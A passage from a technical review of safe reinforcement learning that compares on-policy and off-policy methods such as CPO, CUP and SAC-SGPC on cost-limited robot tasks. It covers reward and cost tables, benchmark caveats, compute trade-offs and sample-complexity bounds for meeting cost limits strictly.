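Liu, Zhang and Cong compared SAC-SGPC, their off-policy method that pulls the actor towards safer actions, with two on-policy methods, CPO and CUP. All three trained for 1 million environment steps on the first four tasks in the table and 3 million on the other four. As in the paper's off-policy comparison, the cost limit was 25 and each method had five training runs. The table gives reward, then test cost. It also includes SAC-Lag, trained for the same number of steps, to show what a replay buffer achieves without SGPC's correction.

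| Task | CPO | CUP | SAC-Lag | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,369; 35.2 | 2,164; 51.5 | 1,331; 22.1 | 2,886; 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,802; 30.4 | 1,727; 17.8 | 3,322; 195.3 | 2,658; 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1,105; 61.1 | 1,386; 10.9 | 932; 17.1 | 1,121; 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 1,520; 44.9 | 2,136; 119.4 | 921; 27.1 | 2,831; 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,393; 1.7 | 3,966; 13.8 | 5,974; 0.5 | 6,006; 0.0 |
| Point robot, goal | 7.1; 19.4 | 9.9; 18.5 | 20.6; 21.3 | 25.6; 12.6 |
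| Car robot, goal | 12.1; 29.6 | 17.2; 11.9 | 34.8; 25.9 | 31.8; 13.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 12.0; 31.1 | 6.9; 24.4 | 32.6; 26.9 | 29.4; 14.4 |

On the Point robot's goal task, SAC-SGPC earned 2.6 times the reward of CUP and 3.6 times that of CPO, both on-policy methods, at a lower cost than either. SAC-Lag without SGPC's correction also earned at least twice the reward of either on-policy method on all three navigation tasks, so most of the reward gap there comes from ordinary off-policy learning. The correction mainly lowers the cost.

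The results on the speed tasks are less one-sided. SAC-Lag earned less than both on-policy methods on the ant, Hopper and Walker2d, although the on-policy methods often broke the speed limit to earn more. On Hopper, CUP stayed well within the cost limit and earned more than any of the seven off-policy methods in the study, including SAC-SGPC. If most of the variation is between training runs, CUP's lead over SAC-SGPC is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real, but five runs are too few to be certain.

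Policies trained on fresh data were not reliably safe at this budget. CPO exceeded the cost limit on six of the eight tasks, SAC-Lag on four, CUP on two and SAC-SGPC on none. One of CPO's six violations is less certain, because its cost of 29.6 on the Car robot's goal task has a standard deviation of 108.5, so a few episodes with very high costs could explain the excess.

Too few updates probably hurt the on-policy methods. With batches of 50,000 steps, as in some of CPO's original experiments, a million steps allow only 20 policy updates, while an off-policy method that updates after every step makes a million. Smaller batches would allow CPO more updates, but each would use a noisier cost estimate.

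CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, and Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge that both may need more steps to stabilise. The comparison therefore measures how much each method learns in a fixed number of steps, and on-policy methods may catch up later. In Latyshev and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, PPO-Lagrangian had almost matched CVPO's reward after 5 million steps on the Point and Car robots' goal tasks, but was still far behind on the button task.

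A saving in steps is harder to calculate than a difference in reward because it depends on how many steps CPO or CUP would need to reach SAC-SGPC's reward, and on most tasks training ended before they reached it. GePPO's 15 to 77 per cent saving in steps is a direct measurement, but its tasks had no cost limit.

### How the safety record changed

A few years ago, replay buffers looked like a poor choice for tasks with a cost limit. Li and colleagues cite the benchmark published with the 2023 software library OmniSafe as evidence that off-policy methods struggled to meet the limit both during data collection and after training. Off-policy baselines that used a Lagrange multiplier showed the same weakness in the 2022 tests of CVPO.

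These results come from earlier methods, most of which did little to correct underestimated costs. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that errors in estimated cost make off-policy methods less suited to a Lagrange multiplier than on-policy ones. But they report that CAL, which deliberately raises its cost estimates, matched the final performance of leading on-policy methods with far fewer samples and had fewer violations during training.

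Li and colleagues compared COX-Q, their method with cost-limited exploration, against four on-policy methods on each set of robot tasks, using ten runs per method. On the speed tasks, COX-Q learned much faster, and its test cost dropped well below the limit while its training cost stayed near the limit. An on-policy method would have to be just as cautious in training to leave such a wide margin in testing.

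Fresh data had a clearer safety advantage on the five navigation tasks, where the cost limit was 10. The on-policy methods kept to the limit, whereas COX-Q exceeded it early in training because its critics underestimated the sparse costs. However, the on-policy methods earned much less reward than the off-policy ones. This may partly explain their safety, since a robot that rarely reaches a button has fewer chances to hit something on the way.

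### Why the numbers can't be pooled

An average over these studies would mix different problems. The table lists some of the settings in the two most recent ones.

| Experiment | Cost limit per episode | Steps per episode | Runs per method | Reports training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Cong, all tasks | 25 (also 15 and 5) | 1,000 | 5 | No |
| Li and colleagues, speed | 5 in the main text, 25 in the appendix | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
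| Li and colleagues, navigation | 10 | 400 | 10 | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, driving | 0.01 | 240 | 1 | As a count of unsafe events |

Some of these differences are misleading. The navigation cost limits of 10 and 25 are equally strict, because Li and colleagues made each time step 2.5 times longer, so their 400 steps last as long as 1,000 ordinary ones. A robot that spends 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards has a cost of 10 over 400 steps and 25 over 1,000. But comparing raw step counts would overstate the efficiency of COX-Q, because a million of the longer steps cover as much driving as 2.5 million ordinary ones.

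On the speed tasks, where the episodes are equally long, a limit of 5 is five times stricter than a limit of 25, and this can change the reward a good deal. In tests by Liu, Zhang and Cong, CVPO's reward on Walker2d fell from 2,144 with a limit of 25 to 1,287 with a limit of 5, although individual runs varied widely. SAC-SGPC's reward fell only from 2,831 to 2,601. Because a stricter limit can reduce one method's reward much more than another's, the ranking of two methods can depend on which limit the researchers chose.

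The same method can get very different results on tasks with the same name. On the Point robot's goal task, CVPO earned a reward of 26.8 after 3 million steps in Liu, Zhang and Cong's study, but 15.3 after 5 million in Latyshev and colleagues' study. Sensor settings may be part of the reason, since Liu, Zhang and Cong gave the robot 90 distance readings for each type of object, and finer readings make it easier to locate a hazard.

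The amount of computation per step also varies. CAL normally makes 20 updates per environment step, but Li and colleagues ran it with one. Their result is a fair test of CAL on tasks with costs of 0 or 1, but it doesn't show how quickly CAL can learn from its usual, more informative cost signals.

Tuning is another source of bias, because researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than its competitors. Safe methods also have more to tune, since the multiplier and any safety margin have their own settings. Liu, Zhang and Cong ran CPO, CUP and most of their off-policy baselines with OmniSafe's code, and used its default settings unless they stated otherwise. Li and colleagues used OmniSafe's recommended settings for runs of a million steps, but changed some to speed up training.

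The tasks also leave out much of what makes real interaction expensive. In the navigation tasks, a robot can drive through a hazard undamaged and keep going, so nobody has to repair it or carry it back to the start. On the humanoid task, all the methods in the first table were well under the limit, so the task barely tests how they handle a constraint. Liu, Zhang and Cong report test cost but not training cost.

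### When computation costs more than samples

Off-policy methods save environment steps partly by doing more computation per step. With 20 updates per step, an off-policy run of 500,000 steps makes 10 million updates. PPO with the settings described earlier makes 320 updates per batch of 2,048 steps, or about 1.6 million in a run of 10 million steps. The off-policy run uses a twentieth of the data but makes over six times as many updates.

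Which run finishes first depends on how long a step takes. Suppose each update takes 5 milliseconds and the computer doesn't update the networks while collecting data. On a real robot with 50-millisecond steps, the on-policy run would take about 141 hours and the off-policy run about 21. In a simulator that takes 0.05 milliseconds per step, the on-policy run would take 2.3 hours and the off-policy run about 14.

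Parallel simulation makes this reversal more likely, because hundreds of copies of the environment can run at once on a graphics processor. Simulated collisions harm nobody, so there is no safety reason to limit the number of steps. If the developer only needs a good policy at the end, an on-policy method that collects ten times as much data may still take less computing time.

Off-policy methods can use parallel simulation too. Li and colleagues ran 64 copies of the speed tasks and 128 of the driving tasks, and updated the networks less often to save time. Training on the driving tasks still took so long that they trained each method only once. SGPC adds computation because its cost critic evaluates 16 or 64 candidate actions for every state in an update. Neither study reports training times, so there is no direct measurement of the computation needed to save each step.

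### When the limit applies during data collection

When costs are sparse, fresh data is better if the agent mainly needs to know whether its current policy meets the limit. A batch of 50,000 steps contains 50 full episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average has a standard error of about 2.8, which is accurate enough to tell a policy with an average cost of 35 from one with 25. A cost critic would have to estimate the same average from batches of 256 transitions, each with about six hazard contacts.

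When accidents are so rare that most fresh batches contain none, a replay buffer has the advantage because it keeps the few that were recorded. An agent can also use both fresh and replayed data, as OmniSafe's version of SAC-Lag does.

The better choice also depends on what the cost limit is for. If the aim is to minimise total damage, an off-policy run that exceeds the limit can be better because it is much shorter. But if the limit is a ceiling throughout data collection, such as a permitted level of exposure for people working near the robot, a shorter run doesn't make up for exceeding it.

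An on-policy method stays within a cost limit only after it has learned to do so. In the driving tests, the on-policy method had the most unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. When the limit applies from the first episode, fresh data are useful only if the initial policy is already safe.

### What zero violation costs in theory

The amount of data also depends on how strictly the final policy must meet the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied two versions of the problem. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy must come within ε of the best reward and may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it must come equally close to the best reward without exceeding the limit at all. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample requirements are

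relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the difference between the cost limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. Meeting the limit approximately, the relaxed case, needs essentially no more data than a problem with no cost limit. Meeting it exactly multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). The table applies this factor to an episode limit of 25, or about 2.5 after discounting at γ = 0.99.

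| Cost of the safest policy, per episode | ζ | Strict requirement, relative to relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1,600 times |
| 15 | 1.0 | 10,000 times |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40,000 times |

The increase comes from the safety margin. Like DPDL, the algorithm plans for a slightly tighter limit, so that errors in its estimates can't push the true cost over the actual limit. Tightening the limit can reduce the reward. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 100. When the best policy is exactly at the limit, following the safest policy in a fraction p of episodes lowers the average cost by pζ and the reward by at most 100p. Each unit of cost removed this way can therefore reduce the reward by up to 100/ζ.

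With ζ = 2.5, each unit of margin lowers the reward by 40. An algorithm that may lose only 0.25 in reward must therefore keep its margin below about 0.006, and its cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.25, an accuracy of about 0.25 is enough. Strict feasibility needs estimates 40 times as accurate, which takes 1,600 times as many samples because the number of samples grows with the square of the accuracy. With ζ = 0.5, each unit of margin lowers the reward by 200, which gives the factor of 40,000.

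For 1,000 states with five actions each and ε = 0.25, the relaxed formula gives 80 billion samples, and the strict one gives 128 trillion if a policy with no cost exists. These totals are for the hardest problems of that size and an algorithm that learns about each state separately. A neural network can generalise between similar states, so the totals don't predict what a robot would need. But Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ on every problem. In the hard cases, a tiny error in estimated cost can make the best policy look unsafe, and the algorithm then chooses one with much less reward.

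*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) derives a sample requirement for strict feasibility that also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²) when reward and cost are long-run averages per step rather than discounted sums.

Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can return a next state for any state and action, including a state right beside a hazard. A real robot has to travel to each state first. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes this assumption. For episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one, where ζ is now in units of cost per episode. With 1,000-step episodes, a cost limit of 25 and a safest policy that incurs no cost, the strict requirement is again 1,600 times the relaxed one.

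Their algorithm also discards data. It re-estimates the effects of an action in a given state whenever the number of times it has tried that action there doubles, and uses only the observations since the last re-estimate. After the 1,024th try, for example, it uses only the latest 512. The proof relies on these re-estimates being rare. Because the algorithm always uses at least about a quarter of its observations, discarding the others changes the amount of data required only by a constant factor. Discarding data is therefore not necessarily wasteful if the amount kept grows with the total, but an on-policy method's batch usually stays the same size throughout training.

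The strict guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies used in training at random for each episode. If the mixture meets the limit, so does the average expected cost over all training episodes, but individual policies can still exceed it. For example, 100 early episodes with an expected cost of 40 and 300 later ones with an expected cost of 20 average exactly 25, so the guarantee would hold even though the robot was well over the limit for the first quarter of its training.
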